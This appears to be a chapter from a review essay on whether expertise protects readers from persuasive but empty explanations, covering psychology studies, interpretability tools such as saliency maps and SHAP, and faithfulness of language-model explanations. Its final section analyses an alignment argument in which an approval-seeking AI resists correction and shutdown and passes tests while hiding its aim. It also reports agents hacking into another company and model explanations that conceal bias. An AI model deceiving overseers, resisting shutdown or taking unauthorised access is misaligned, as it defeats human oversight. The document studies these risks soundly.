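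The neuroscientists in the 2008 experiment were no better than novices at telling good explanations from bad ones, which seems to conflict with the 2019 averages. Differences between the texts may explain this. In 2008 every bad explanation restated the finding, whereas the bad lizard explanation of 2016 offers a reason that doesn't fit the facts. Readers have to compare that reason with the finding to reject it, and graduate training may improve that skill.

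The experts' ratings also varied more for bad explanations than for good ones, with standard deviations of 1.97 and 1.56. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, more than a quarter of those given to bad explanations were positive. The wider spread could have arisen because insiders were strict and outsiders lenient, or because some bad explanations were worse than others.

The averages combine padded and unpadded texts, so they don't measure the allure effect. Experts could have marked down bad explanations in every science and still given an extra half point for a mention of molecules. The averages also combine readers' own fields with other people's, and the three accounts differ mainly on that comparison.

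Other evidence on the allure effect outside a reader's field is indirect. For example, the effect almost disappeared among the science graduates in Väth and colleagues' survey, but that estimate comes from a straight line fitted through all six levels of expertise, so it also depends on the ratings of professors and school-leavers.

### Chemists explaining planets

In a different kind of experiment, scientists produced their own explanations for things well outside their fields. Horne, Kobaş and Cimpian (2025), in *Historical and experimental evidence that inherent properties are overweighted in early scientific explanation*, studied what they call the inherence bias, a tendency to explain something by its intrinsic features and neglect its context and its relations to other things. A person shows the bias if she attributes a planet's thin atmosphere to what the planet is made of and doesn't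 think of the star it orbits.

Horne and colleagues studied how major explanations changed over the history of Western science. Early explanations tended to favour inherent properties, and later ones used outside factors more consistently. They also ran seven experiments with 1,673 laypeople, including children, and two with 275 scientists from leading departments around the world. When the scientists explained unfamiliar phenomena, they too gave more weight to inherent properties and less to outside factors than established science does.

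In *The Inherence Bias in Scientific Explanation*, Horne, Kobas and Cimpian (2023) planned one of their experiments with scientists before collecting any data. They would email chemists, biologists and neuroscientists in top-ranked departments and ask each person who agreed to take part one of three questions: why planets lose mass, why their atmospheres differ in density, or why their magnetospheres (the regions that their magnetic fields dominate) differ in size. The researchers would then teach the participants that a planet's composition and its distance from its star can both matter, and have them use a percentage slider to show how much each factor explains. They would compare the answers with figures from a physics simulator.

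The plan excluded anyone who got at least five of six questions right on an astronomy quiz, leaving only outsiders to the subject. It set a minimum sample of 84, calculated from a bias of about 0.4 standard deviations in pilot studies with undergraduates.

Horne and colleagues trace the bias to limits on attention and memory, which narrow the range of hypotheses people first consider. That can explain why a chemist who is asked about atmospheres names only composition. It explains less well why she would still overrate composition on the slider, when she already knows about both factors. She may be reluctant to give up her first guess, a problem that a reader who hadn't made a guess would not have.

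The simulator also makes a less secure standard than established physics would. How much of the variation in a set of planets each factor explains depends on which planets are in the set. Suppose that composition and distance have equally strong effects and vary equally. Each then accounts for half of the variation. If the distances vary half as much and nothing else changes, composition accounts for

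1 ÷ (1 + ¼) = 80 per cent.

A scientist who answers 70 per cent overrates composition for one set of planets and underrates it for the other, even though her view of the physics is the same. According to the plan, the simulated figures are approximate, and a chemist's failure to mention the star is stronger evidence of bias than a slider answer that is moderately too high.

These experiments count against the idea that scientific training protects readers completely in every field. They are less informative about whether it gives partial protection, because that requires comparing the scientists with laypeople who explain the same phenomena under the same conditions.

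Horne, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Inherence Bias in Practicing Scientists*, planned a study that came closer to comparing the same person inside and outside her field. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh would each explain three observations, one from biology, one from chemistry and one from astrophysics. In a chemical case, someone might point to the composition of the substances or to the shape of the vessel. A chemist would explain one observation from her own science and two from others. But the team planned only to explore the link between field and inherence bias, and made no prediction about it. They aimed for at least 50 people in total, drawn from every science department except psychology, and a sample near that minimum would include only a few chemists.

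*Expertise mitigates the inherence bias in everyday explanations* reports two studies, with 391 participants in all, that looked directly for a link between expertise and this bias. Participants rated how far they agreed with inherent and outside explanations of various phenomena. They also reported their expertise in the relevant subjects, for instance by how many books or articles they had read. In both studies, people with more expertise showed less bias toward inherent explanations. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that experts can recall more about a subject, including facts about context. Such knowledge would not help with another subject, so the result fits the view that protection stays within a field.

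Eriksson found no such benefit from reading, but he asked about research reports of any kind, whereas the studies of inherence asked about reading on the topic itself. Those studies relied on self-reports, though, and people who think carefully about a subject may also read more about it.

The inherence bias may help explain the appeal of reductive information, which usually concerns what a thing is made of or what happens inside it. The good explanation of the lizards' bobbing refers to a rival, while the irrelevant sentence refers to the lizard's own testosterone. An outsider who looks for causes inside things might find the sentence about testosterone natural. This is only a guess, because these experiments didn't ask anyone to rate explanations with irrelevant material added. If it is right, scientists outside their fields should be more vulnerable to reductive padding than to irrelevant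 remarks about context.

### Why skill might not travel

Kilov (2020) argues in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* that expertise in general fails outside narrow conditions. Air-traffic controllers keep track of many aircraft at once, but when researchers tested their memory for shapes and colours in 1960, they did no better than the general population. Highly skilled Tetris players are better than less skilled players at mentally rotating Tetris pieces, but not other shapes. Similarly, one study of surgeons found no correlation between years of practice and performance on a keyhole surgery simulator.

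Experts sometimes adapt worse than beginners. When researchers made arbitrary changes to the rules of bridge, expert players generally suffered more than novices. Expert accountants were worse than novices at applying a new tax law that replaced a rule they knew. Of the results in Kilov's review, these bear most on the forecast that a neighbouring field is dangerous, because neighbouring fields often use the same words under different rules. His example is "function", which means one thing in evolutionary explanations and apparently another in medicine. A biologist reading a medical text may take the word in the sense she knows and think the text explains something it doesn't.

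Kilov gives two reasons why a general method of checking arguments can also fail to carry over to another field. One is that a person must recognise that a problem calls for the method. He imagines a traveller who wants to take 100 evenly spaced photographs on a 250-kilometre trip, with the first at the starting point and the last at the destination. Asked how far apart to take them, many people divide 250 by 100 and answer 2.5 kilometres, but 100 photographs have only 99 gaps between them. A fence builder might get this right, having learned that a fence needs one more post than it has gaps.

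Kilov's other reason is that even using the right method may require knowledge of the subject. He knows that a trial of a new way to teach mathematics needs a control group whose children resemble the others in relevant respects, but he would have to learn from research on mathematics education which of the many possible differences matter, from parents' schooling to early experience of board games.

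The same difficulty affects a reader who deletes a sentence to see whether an explanation loses anything. Suppose an article says that prices rose, though neither output nor the supply of money had changed, because the velocity of money increased. To a philosopher, this may look like a cause. But economists calculate the velocity of money as

velocity = (price level × output) ÷ money supply.

If output and the money supply are constant, velocity goes up exactly when prices do, so the sentence amounts to "prices rose because prices rose." As with the pill described as a hypnotic, only a reader who knows what the term means will notice the circularity. A philosopher could catch it by asking how economists measure velocity, a good general question, but nothing in the sentence would make her suspect that the answer matters.

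Many philosophers would object that they question speakers from other specialities every week. Kilov quotes Jonardon Ganeri, who credits philosophers with a shared set of tools for handling disagreement, such as spotting inconsistencies and finding hidden assumptions. Kilov replies that people remember the good questions from a seminar and forget the bad ones. He suggests recording all the questions asked at a sample of seminars and checking what share came from people without expertise in the topic. Testing Ganeri's claim would also require judging the quality of the questions, preferably without knowing who asked them.

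Kilov's argument has a limit when applied to readers, because he denies that philosophers have general skills at an expert level, while a reader is protected if she does somewhat better than a layperson. Much of his evidence also comes from surgery, games and sport, where people must act fast or move precisely. He allows that some skills generalise, such as reading, though he suspects that skills become narrower as tasks become more demanding. Noticing that a plainly worded explanation repeats itself is probably closer to ordinary reading than to keyhole surgery. The wide gap in the 2019 averages suggests that some skill of this kind carries over.

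### Feedback and trespassing

Kilov also mentions a habit that the novelist Michael Crichton described in 2002 and named the Gell-Mann Amnesia effect. A physicist reads a newspaper article on physics and sees that it gets the story backwards, then turns the page and trusts what the same newspaper writes about Palestine. This is an anecdote, and Kilov discusses only what would follow "if such an effect exists". If it does, expertise protects readers within their own field, but the errors they find there don't make them more skeptical of the newspaper's other articles.

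In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein give a reason to expect this kind of failure. They argue that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the situations she judges are regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and when she has had long practice with feedback on her judgements. Chess meets both conditions, but picking shares doesn't, however experienced the investor. Feeling confident is a poor sign that the conditions hold. Kilov similarly notes that professors of political science and political journalists predict events no better than the average reader of the New York Times, and that a fund manager's results in one year are barely related to results in the next.

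A scientist gets some feedback on explanations in her own field, because experiments fail and reviewers object. When she reads about economics for pleasure, nobody tells her that an article she admired explained nothing. She could read such articles for 30 years and get no better at judging them. She would probably learn more of their vocabulary, which could make her feel more competent.

Circular explanations are a partial exception. In plain wording, they have the same form in economics as in biology, and teachers in any subject may correct students who write them. So Kahneman and Klein's conditions can hold across fields for spotting circularity, though they seldom do for judging whether a technical term is relevant. If that is right, an expert's good-bad gap should stay wide when she reads outside her field, but an irrelevant term from that other field may sway her as much as it would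 a layperson. The 2019 averages fit the first prediction but don't test the second.

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls experts trespassers when they judge questions in a field where they lack expertise. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer, against the conclusions of medical researchers. Ballantyne argues that trespassing is common, especially in research that combines fields, and that recognising this should make people more modest about their judgements.

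Many questions belong to no single field. Deciding whether to close schools in an epidemic takes epidemiology, economics and knowledge of how children learn, and few people are experts in all three. Hardly anyone could speak on such questions if trespassers had to stay silent, but Ballantyne asks them only to be modest, so this mostly shows how widely his advice applies. A stronger objection is that a trespasser's skills sometimes transfer. A statistician who finds an arithmetical error in a medical trial doesn't need to know medicine to be right about the error. But she may be wrong that it undermines the trial's conclusion, because doctors may have other grounds for believing it.

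Modesty may also make a reader easier to impress. A modest outsider has even more reason than Cruz and Lombrozo's laypeople to assume that somebody else understands what an unfamiliar term contributes. If she suspects that a remark about hydrolysis adds nothing to an explanation, but then remembers that she is no chemist, she may decide that she has missed something and rate the explanation higher. Eriksson's technical graduates perhaps did well because they lacked this modesty, though the same confidence would mislead them about a sound chemistry paper. Ballantyne's advice improves calibration by making readers less sure of their verdicts, but it may increase the allure effect.

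### An experiment that could settle it

To separate the accounts, an experimenter needs the same people to judge explanations inside and outside their fields. She might recruit biologists, chemists, economists and philosophers with doctorates, along with laypeople who never went to university. Everyone would read about biology, chemistry and economics. The irrelevant material would also come from all three fields, so a text about lizards might include an empty remark about testosterone, chemical bonds or markets.

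Crossing topics with padding in this way separates knowledge of the topic from knowledge of the field the padding comes from, which the ladder of sciences mixes together. If chemists resist chemical padding in a text about prices and economists fall for it, the protection comes from knowing the field that supplied the padding. If economists resist it because they know how prices work, knowledge of the topic is enough. It would be evidence that training in argument protects readers if philosophers resisted padding from every field. If chemists are more susceptible to biological padding than laypeople are, a little knowledge would be harmful. The experimenter should also measure reflection and numeracy, because differences in these could be mistaken for effects of training. Väth and colleagues cite research linking low scores on both to the acceptance of impressive nonsense.

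Ratings vary so much from one finding to another that, with only a few texts from each science, an experimenter could mistake an unusually persuasive text about economics for an effect of reading outside one's field. Giving every group the same texts can prevent this, because each text is then inside some readers' field and outside that of others. Each reader should see only one version of each text.

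Some texts should contain technical material that does help explain the finding, a control the 2008 experiment lacked. This control matters even more when people read outside their field, because readers who can't judge relevance might protect themselves by distrusting everything.

The sample need not be enormous. Suppose that padding a text with irrelevant material raises its ratings by a quarter of a standard deviation, the average across published experiments, and that knowledge removes this effect only in the reader's own field. Suppose also that ratings vary by about 1.8 points, as in the 2019 study, and that each person rates four padded and four unpadded texts in her field and the same number outside it. A study of about 125 people would then have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between fields. If knowledge only halves the effect, the study would need about 500 people. Both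 figures assume that padding affects everyone equally, which it surely doesn't, so a careful researcher would recruit more. She would need that many people in each group whose protection she wanted to measure separately.

The comparison would fail if the laypeople showed no allure effect, as in Wilson and colleagues' experiments. The experimenter could lower this risk by focusing on circular explanations, the only kind that benefited from jargon in Cruz and Lombrozo's work. She could also ask readers to say how well they understood each text and then explain it in their own words. Outsiders who were drawn to the padding but knew they hadn't understood would at least know to ask someone, while those who thought they had understood would probably repeat the explanation to others.

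## How machine learning researchers judge explanations of their own models

Machine learning researchers have an advantage over most people who read explanations in their own field, because they can experiment on the thing being explained. They can change a neural network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run it again the same afternoon, whereas a neuroscientist can't rewire a frontal lobe to test a claim about it. Kahneman and Klein would expect people who regularly get such feedback to develop good intuitions. If knowing a field protects readers anywhere, it should protect these researchers when they read explanations of their own models.

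### Data scientists and the age of 38

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) asked six data scientists at a large technology company what commonly goes wrong in their work, then built six of these problems into a task for 11 other data scientists. The task used American census data from 1994 and a model that predicted from it whether a person earned more than $50,000.

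Each participant got one of two tools for explaining the model. Six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, such as age or education, so anyone can plot each feature's contribution. The other five used SHAP, a program that divides the credit for a prediction among the features.

One of the problems concerned missing ages, which analysts often fill in with the average. The researchers replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average, 38. The model then predicted unusually high incomes for people of 38, and the charts showed a spike at that age. Only four of the 11 participants suspected anything. Another accepted the spike, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

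Only one participant noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category under three names. On average, participants caught about two and a half of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion. Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people who rated their own experience of machine learning at 3 or more out of 7. They asked what the axis with the scores meant on each of three kinds of chart. These are the percentages who gave each kind of answer:

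| Description of the axis | Chart of one prediction | Chart of one feature | Chart of the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| **Partly accurate** | 16.4 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| **Repeated the axis title** | 23.4 | 43.0 | 48.2 |
| **No understanding** | 54.6 | 47.6 | 48.0 |

Nearly half of the participants gave a circular explanation of the whole-model chart, like "The axis shows the SHAP value."

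People can use a chart without being able to define its axes, though. The survey also asked questions with correct answers, such as which feature was the third most important, and participants who had used machine learning for longer did better on these. Participants who were more confident in their understanding also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49), so they had some sense of how well they were reading the charts.

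About half of the survey's participants saw doctored charts, in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, which was the right reaction to a model that seemed to rely on trivial features. But they were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model just as ready for use. With about 100 people in each group, the survey had a less than even chance of detecting a difference smaller than about 0.28 standard deviations. Across all the charts, around two thirds of participants favoured putting the model into use. One participant who saw a doctored chart explained the prediction by the person's schooling, job and marriage, and concluded that it "makes actual sense".

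Several participants in the smaller study trusted the tools because they were public and popular. One guessed that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Cruz and Lombrozo's laypeople apparently reasoned similarly about jargon, assuming that somebody else understood what it added. But the participants in the smaller study were reading about their own subject, and they could have looked up how SHAP computes its scores in the tutorial they were given.

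Experience did help. The longer people had used machine learning, the less they trusted the explanations and the model, and the less ready for use they thought the model was. The correlation between experience and confidence in the explanations was only −0.17, which accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation, though Kaur and colleagues call the correlations strong. It might have been larger if they hadn't excluded people with little or no experience, since a narrow range of experience tends to shrink a correlation. Because of that exclusion, the survey also can't show how much better the data scientists were than laypeople.

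Better teaching might have narrowed the gap between confidence and understanding. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports interviews with ten practitioners, most of whom used a different explanation tool successfully despite struggling with background ideas such as how common each outcome was to begin with. The researchers concluded that even experienced practitioners need well-designed tutorials. People who agree to be interviewed about a tool are probably more patient with it than people working to a deadline.

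### Numbers without labels

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) did include untrained readers, comparing 96 undergraduates on an AI course in the United States with 83 Mechanical Turk workers who had no knowledge of programming or AI. The groups did not differ detectably in age or amount of education. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots made identical moves and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in ordinary English, another only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed a row of unlabelled numbers.

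The numbers were Q-values, which estimate how much future reward each possible action will lead to. All three robots chose the action with the highest Q-value, so the numbers determined the moves, but nobody could learn from them why one action had a higher value than another.

Participants ranked the robots on understandability, intelligence, friendliness, how much confidence they inspired and whether they deserved a second chance after failing. The students put the robot that gave reasons first on everything. They found the robot that gave numbers harder to understand than the one that only announced its moves, but also more intelligent. One student wrote that they did not understand its method but could see it was using "some mathematical calculations". Many students also thought they could use the numbers to find faults in the robot, though only a small minority worked out what the numbers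 meant.

The untrained participants showed no preference between the robots on intelligence, but preferred the announcements to the numbers on everything else. Some were impressed by the numbers because they couldn't follow them. As one put it, "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers and that the students were more inclined to over-trust them. The evidence that the students were more inclined to do so is mixed. Overall, their odds of ranking the robot with the numbers higher were about 2.2 times those of the other group, but the difference was not significant for intelligence alone (p = .178). It was largest for understandability, where the students' odds were nearly nine times as high. The students had just taken exams on the method that produces Q-values, so some of this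 gap may reflect knowledge rather than over-trust. The ranking also allowed no ties, so participants who thought that three robots making the same moves were equally clever still had to put one first, with only the explanations to go on.

These students' reaction can be reconciled with Eriksson's finding that technical graduates were unimpressed by a meaningless equation, because his equation was unrelated to the abstract it appeared in, while Q-values determine how the robot moves. The students correctly saw that the numbers mattered but misjudged what they could do with them, which is a more natural mistake for someone halfway through a subject. Atir and Dunning's finance students, who had learned enough to supply a meaning for a term they had never seen, seem to have been in much the same position.

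The researchers generated the most popular robot's reasons with a program designed to produce plausible rationales, in the words a person might use if he had made the move himself. Unlike the numbers, these reasons answered the question "why?", but they hadn't determined the robot's choice. A reader who wants a sensible story should rank that robot first, while one who wants to know what the machine computed has more reason to prefer the numbers. The rankings can't show which of these the readers wanted.

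### Speculation and spare equations

Students and data scientists mostly read the output of other people's tools, but researchers also write explanations for one another. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), themselves machine learning researchers, argued, among other complaints, that papers in their field present speculation as explanation. Readers then accept it, they said, because it appears in a scientific paper by presumed experts.

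Lipton and Steinhardt's main example is batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network while it trains. The paper that introduced it attributed its success to reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the distribution of those signals during training. Lipton and Steinhardt object that the paper never specified how to measure this shift, so nobody could tell whether the claim was true. They also mention work suggesting that the explanation may be wrong. A later paper nevertheless described internal covariate shift as a well-known problem.

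The published explanation of batch normalisation used the field's own jargon, and its readers were specialists. Feedback should protect specialists from bad explanations, but theirs was about whether the method worked. An engineer who adds batch normalisation finds out by evening whether the network trains better. If it does, she has no practical reason to ask whether the explanation is correct, and the method's success may even seem to confirm it.

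Lipton and Steinhardt also criticize "mathiness", the economist Paul Romer's word for mathematics that is only loosely connected to the prose. Early in his doctorate, Lipton wrote a paper that an experienced colleague said needed more equations. The colleague was describing how reviewers behave, not recommending the practice. Steinhardt admits that a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" in one of his own papers had little bearing on the proposed method but might have made the work seem deeper.

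A theorem in the paper on Adam, a widely used procedure for adjusting a network's weights, is a more telling case. The theorem covered only convex problems, which are shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, but the paper was about messier problems. Other researchers later showed that the proof was wrong, an error the paper's reviewers had evidently missed. Adam worked well in practice, so the theorem was probably unnecessary.

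If reviewers do reward unnecessary equations, mathematical training protects them less than Eriksson's experiment suggests. His graduates had no stake in the abstracts, while a reviewer who calls a theorem irrelevant has to be sure she hasn't missed its point. But one colleague's advice is weak evidence about reviewers in general. Lipton and Steinhardt chose their examples to illustrate a pattern, mostly from researchers they admired. They didn't count how often it occurs, and they say they did not attempt a balanced view. Their essay does show that some insiders could recognise decoration when they looked for it, including in their own work.

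They also give examples of how to avoid the problem. The paper that introduced dropout, a method of training a network with randomly chosen parts switched off, compares the method at length with sexual reproduction. It does so only in a section headed "Motivation", so readers can enjoy the analogy without mistaking it for a finding.

### Maps that ignore the network

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. If a network classifies a photograph as a bird and the map highlights the bird, the explanation seems good. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this impression is weak evidence that the explanation is correct.

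Several kinds of map start from the gradient, which measures how much the network's score for "bird" would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Some modify the gradient to get a cleaner picture. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, and another method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's brightness.

Adebayo and colleagues, most of them at Google, reasoned that a map that explains a network's decision must depend on what the network has learned. They took a network trained to classify photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, until nothing it had learned remained. At each stage they made the maps again and compared them with the originals.

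The plain gradient maps changed, as they should, but those from guided backpropagation stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers destroyed. The guided backpropagation maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained network.

In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled 7. The network memorised these wrong labels and did no better than chance on new images. Its guided-backpropagation maps still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer.

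The method that multiplies by brightness is the easiest to illustrate with numbers. In an invented image of four pixels, the object occupies the middle two and the background is black. If the model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, the gradient for each pixel is its weight.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Brightness** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
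| **Trained weights** | 3 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| **Map with trained weights** | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| **Random weights** | −1 | −2 | 3 | 2 |
| **Map with random weights** | 0 | −2 | 3 | 0 |

Black pixels get zero whatever the weights are, so both maps show the object. The plus and minus signs have swapped and pixel 3 now counts for more, but the shape is the same, and a map that shows only strength hides the swap too. In the real experiments, the rank correlation between the original and randomised maps fell to zero almost at once when the researchers took signs into account. But the outline of the bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of the network.

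Like the irrelevant sentence about the frontal lobe, these maps make an explanation look better without depending on the facts they are supposed to explain. Randomising the weights tests for this, much as deleting the sentence would show whether anything is lost. A specialist in neural networks can't tell by looking at a map whether it depends on the weights, because she sees a bird in it as anybody would. Her training helped only by suggesting the experiment.

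Adebayo and colleagues didn't test how many researchers the saliency maps had misled. They inferred the danger from how widely people used the methods and how often visual appeal had guided the design.

One weakness of these tests is that their results depend on the images, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports. The researchers built tasks in which each image contained two objects but only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks because it highlighted the relevant object and produced clearly different maps for a random network. The plain gradient also passed. When an image contains only one object, a map has little else to outline, so two very different networks may produce similar maps. Guided backpropagation therefore has some value, but its tidy outline of a single bird is still poor evidence of how a network recognised the bird.

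Researchers still use the 2018 test, sometimes to claim more than it supports. Adebayo and colleagues offered it as a reason to reject methods that fail it, but a method can pass and still be wrong. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new kind of image classifier and found that the maps changed when the researchers randomised the weights. They took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model uses. But a program that turned the weights into random dots would also pass, since new weights would give new dots.

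### When a language model writes the explanation

Language models now write fluent explanations of charts and of their own answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which reflect the process that produced the answer. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers rely on indirect measures of faithfulness, which sometimes disagree.

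Written explanations can make people feel they understand a model better, whether or not the explanations are faithful. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven explanatory charts, with and without a text written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. On five-point scales, the text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" by 0.35 points and trust in the model's prediction by 0.26. The gain was largest for people with the least experience with such charts.

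That pattern fits the view that knowing a field makes readers harder to impress, but it would also appear if the text taught beginners something that others already knew. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because Truss and colleagues measured how well people felt they understood, not how well they actually understood. They also didn't include wrong explanations for readers to catch. They recruited nobody with a doctorate, so the experiment provides little evidence about researchers.

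The rise in trust may also have come from claims about accuracy in the text. The researchers prompted the model to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. In the text for a chart about faulty circuit boards, it wrote that such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. That alone might make a reader trust the prediction more, without understanding the model that made it any better.

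Recent tests suggest that even a careful reader can't tell from the text alone whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what influenced the model's answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) compared the considerations that a language model's explanations implied were influential with those that actually influenced its answers. On a task about social bias, some explanations hid the effect of bias. On medical questions, some were wrong about which evidence had affected the answer. Close reading can reveal that an explanation is circular, but an unfaithful one may be coherent, relevant and free of jargon, in which case neither a philosopher nor a machine learning researcher would find a fault in the text.

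*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that reading a model's explanation generally made it easier to predict what the same model would do in other cases. But about 7 per cent of the explanations from leading models, and about 15 per cent of those from two small ones, led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die and swerving into four women. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men, which none of the predictors had expected after reading its explanation.

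The predictors in that experiment were language models, so the figures don't measure how often a researcher would be misled. She might do better, having seen models contradict themselves, or worse, if she reads quickly and the explanation resembles one she would have given. She can at least test the explanation as the experimenters did, by changing a detail it doesn't mention and seeing whether the answer changes.

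Running such checks on thousands of answers takes time, so researchers increasingly have models judge the output of other models. But explanations can sway these judges too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept a set of right and wrong answers about images fixed and varied only the explanations attached to them. The judges' verdicts changed with the explanations, by amounts that differed between judges.

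## How machine learning researchers judge alignment arguments

Alignment arguments concern whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend, and what would follow if they did. Machine learning researchers build this kind of system, which seems to qualify them to judge such arguments, though they can't experiment on systems that don't exist yet. How well their training protects them against arguments that only sound good therefore depends on which parts they can still check.

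### One argument in four steps

Suppose a company trains an AI system by rewarding answers that human raters approve of. A system that aims at honesty and one that aims at approval would earn the same rewards, so training could produce the second kind. That system would gain by preventing people from correcting it or switching it off. It would behave well in tests, because bad behaviour would lose it approval. If it became capable enough, people could lose control of it.

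| Step | Claim | What it takes to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Rewarding approved answers can produce a system that aims at approval | Experiments on trained networks |
| **Power** | A system with that aim gains by resisting correction and shutdown | Reasoning about ends and means |
| **Testing** | Tests before release would not reveal the aim | Experiments, and logic about what a test can distinguish |
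| **Danger** | People could therefore lose control of a capable system | Knowledge of security, companies and politics, and some arithmetic |

Expertise in machine learning helps a reader most in judging an alignment argument's claim about training. A researcher knows that a network can score well for the wrong reason, as when an image classifier learns to recognise cows by the grass they stand on. She can train a small system on questions where honesty and flattery earn the same reward, then test it on questions where they would earn different rewards. The result won't show whether a much more capable system would turn out the same way.

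Judging the claim about power takes no knowledge of networks, but it does involve some jargon. Alignment researchers use "instrumental convergence" to mean the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal. Saying that an AI would resist shutdown because of instrumental convergence is circular, because the term only names the tendency. A better explanation is that a system can't achieve its aims once it is switched off. A reader can then ask whether a trained network has aims in this sense, and whether shutdown would frustrate them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company that year to solve a problem. This suggests that agents will take access nobody gave them when it helps with a task, but not that they have lasting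 aims of their own.

The claim about testing is partly statistics. When a system passes a test, a reader should revise her odds that it is honest as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(pass if honest) ÷ P(pass if approval-seeking).

If honest and approval-seeking systems both nearly always pass a test, a pass leaves the odds that a system is honest about the same. If the test catches an approval-seeking system one time in five and an honest system always passes, a pass raises those odds by a factor of only 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. Machine learning researchers can estimate how likely each kind of system is to pass better than most people can, although the history of saliency maps shows that researchers also misjudge what their tools reveal.

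The conclusion about danger depends on every step before it. Suppose a researcher's expertise lets her put the probability of the claim about training between 40 and 60 per cent, but she can only place each of the other three claims, given the ones before it, between 20 and 80 per cent. The probability of the whole chain then lies between 0.4 × 0.2³, or 0.3 per cent, and 0.6 × 0.8³, or 31 per cent. Even if she knew that the claim about training was exactly 50 per cent likely, the range would only narrow to between 0.4 and 26 per cent. Her expertise helps her judge that claim, but most of the uncertainty comes from the other three.

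*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey that asked about some of these matters separately. It surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and about 650 of them judged how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. The median answer was at least an even chance for every trait except that systems would "take actions to attain power". Researchers were therefore most doubtful about the trait that matters for the claim about power, the claim their training least helps them assess. They may have recognised a weak step, or discounted a claim they had no practised way of checking.

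### Twenty-eight conference authors

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran a small pilot study of how machine learning researchers react to introductions to AI safety. They chose authors at random from three major conferences in the field. Twenty-eight people rated a set of readings and a recorded talk from 1 to 7 on how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

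Readers gave the highest ratings to blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, the machine learning researcher who co-wrote the complaint about unnecessary equations. A talk by Gates and an article by Sam Bowman, a language model researcher, came next, followed by pieces by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. Texts by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at a grant-making foundation, and Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, came last. In their comments, readers asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk, and wanted "realistic" rather than "speculative" material.

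These ratings could reflect good judgement. Researchers whose field settles questions by experiment have reason to give less credit to a text that reports no experiments, just as neuroscientists give no credit to an irrelevant remark about the frontal lobe. A long chain of argument also deserves less agreement than a short one, other things equal, because each extra step could be wrong.

The researchers may just as well have preferred a familiar writing style. Any forecast about AI is speculative, including Steinhardt's claim that future systems will differ in kind from present ones. If researchers noticed speculation mainly when a philosopher wrote it, they were responding to style, like the frequent readers in Eriksson's experiment who gave a paper credit for an irrelevant equation.

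The study can't separate these interpretations because the texts differed in many ways at once. Steinhardt's four posts discuss risk mainly in part of the last one, so readers could agree with most of them without accepting anything alarming. Gates is not a machine learning researcher, yet the talk did well, which is slight evidence against the idea that readers trusted only other machine learning researchers. But the talk reported what machine learning researchers think, and the people rating it knew that Gates was running the survey. Gates and Burns also didn't measure whether any text changed a reader's mind. If ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, an average from 28 readers is uncertain by more than half a point either way.

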